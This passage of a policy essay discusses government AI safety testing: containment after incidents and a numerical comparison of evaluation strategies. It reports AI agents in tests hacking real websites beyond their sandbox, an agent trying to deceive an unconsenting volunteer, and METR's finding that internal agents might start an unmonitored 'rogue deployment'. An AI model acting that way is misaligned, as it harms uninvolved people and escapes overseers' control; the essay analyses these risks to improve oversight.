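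AISI now requires its testers to justify any internet access. It is also adding controls on what agents can reach, monitors that can block an action as it happens, and checks to confirm that agents can solve each exercise in the intended way. According to Eastern Eye, AISI suspended further tests of Mythos and reported the incident to the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Clearer instructions should also help, as they did in AISI's later experiment with GPT-6 Astra.

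Private testers had the same problem. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* describes a case at Irregular in which OpenAI's models got internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack. Neither hiring a private firm nor leaving the tests to OpenAI, whose models had broken into Hugging Face, would therefore have removed the risk.

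Government testers need to contain models at least as strictly as people expect developers to. The volunteer whom the agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in a British government experiment and gained nothing from it. Containment also makes tests less realistic, because a real attacker can use the internet, and a model in a sealed network may look less dangerous than it is. AISI could recover some of that realism by putting copies of common websites and tools inside the network.

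AISI intends to have METR review the incident independently. METR has the expertise, but its website lists AISI among its funders. AISI could make the review more convincing by letting METR publish it without AISI's approval.

### Ten evaluations for thirty models

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government evaluator has enough staff for ten full evaluations a year, but developers release 30 models. The models contain 100 serious flaws that their developers have missed: six in each of the ten most capable models and two in each of the other 20. A full evaluation finds half of a model's flaws.

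The evaluator could test all 30 models with a third of the usual effort for each. That would leave time for standard automated tests, which developers have probably run already, so suppose the evaluator finds only 10% of the flaws, or ten in total. It might notice an unexpectedly dangerous model from a little-known company, but it would miss flaws that take patience to exploit, like the two that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

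Full evaluations of the ten most capable models would find 30 flaws but miss the 40 in the other models. Some of the missed flaws could be serious, since a criminal may get more help from a mediocre model with no safeguards than from an excellent one that refuses. The evaluator would also have to guess which models were the most capable before testing them.

Under a third plan, developers would publish their results, and the government would choose ten models by lottery and repeat the developers' main tests. Repeated tests would miss some of the same flaws the developers missed, so suppose each audit finds 30% of a model's flaws. The audits would find ten flaws on average, all of them after release, and the most dangerous model would have a two-in-three chance of not being audited. But no developer could know which of its results the government would check, and a company with five releases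 would have only an 11% chance of avoiding an audit all year.

| Plan | Flaws found | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 30 thinly | 10 | Flaws that take time to find |
| Test the ten most capable in depth | 30 | Everything in the other 20 models |
| Audit ten at random | 10, plus any that developers fix because they fear an audit | Two-thirds of models, perhaps including the most dangerous |

If the threat of an audit led developers to find and fix another 22 flaws themselves, the lottery would do about as well as the in-depth tests. AISI cannot punish a careless developer, so the strength of the threat would depend mainly on AISI's willingness to name the company publicly. In-depth tests also encourage developers to be careful, but only with models they expect the government to test.

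Counting flaws overstates the lottery's benefit, because a flaw in a very capable model can do more damage. The evaluator could test the seven strongest models in depth and audit three of the other 23 at random. It would find about 23 flaws instead of the 30 it could have found, but no developer could assume that a weaker model would escape an audit.

All of these plans start from a list of releases, so they leave out models that developers use only internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a review of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and of how the companies monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. An evaluator that waited for each release could have missed that danger.
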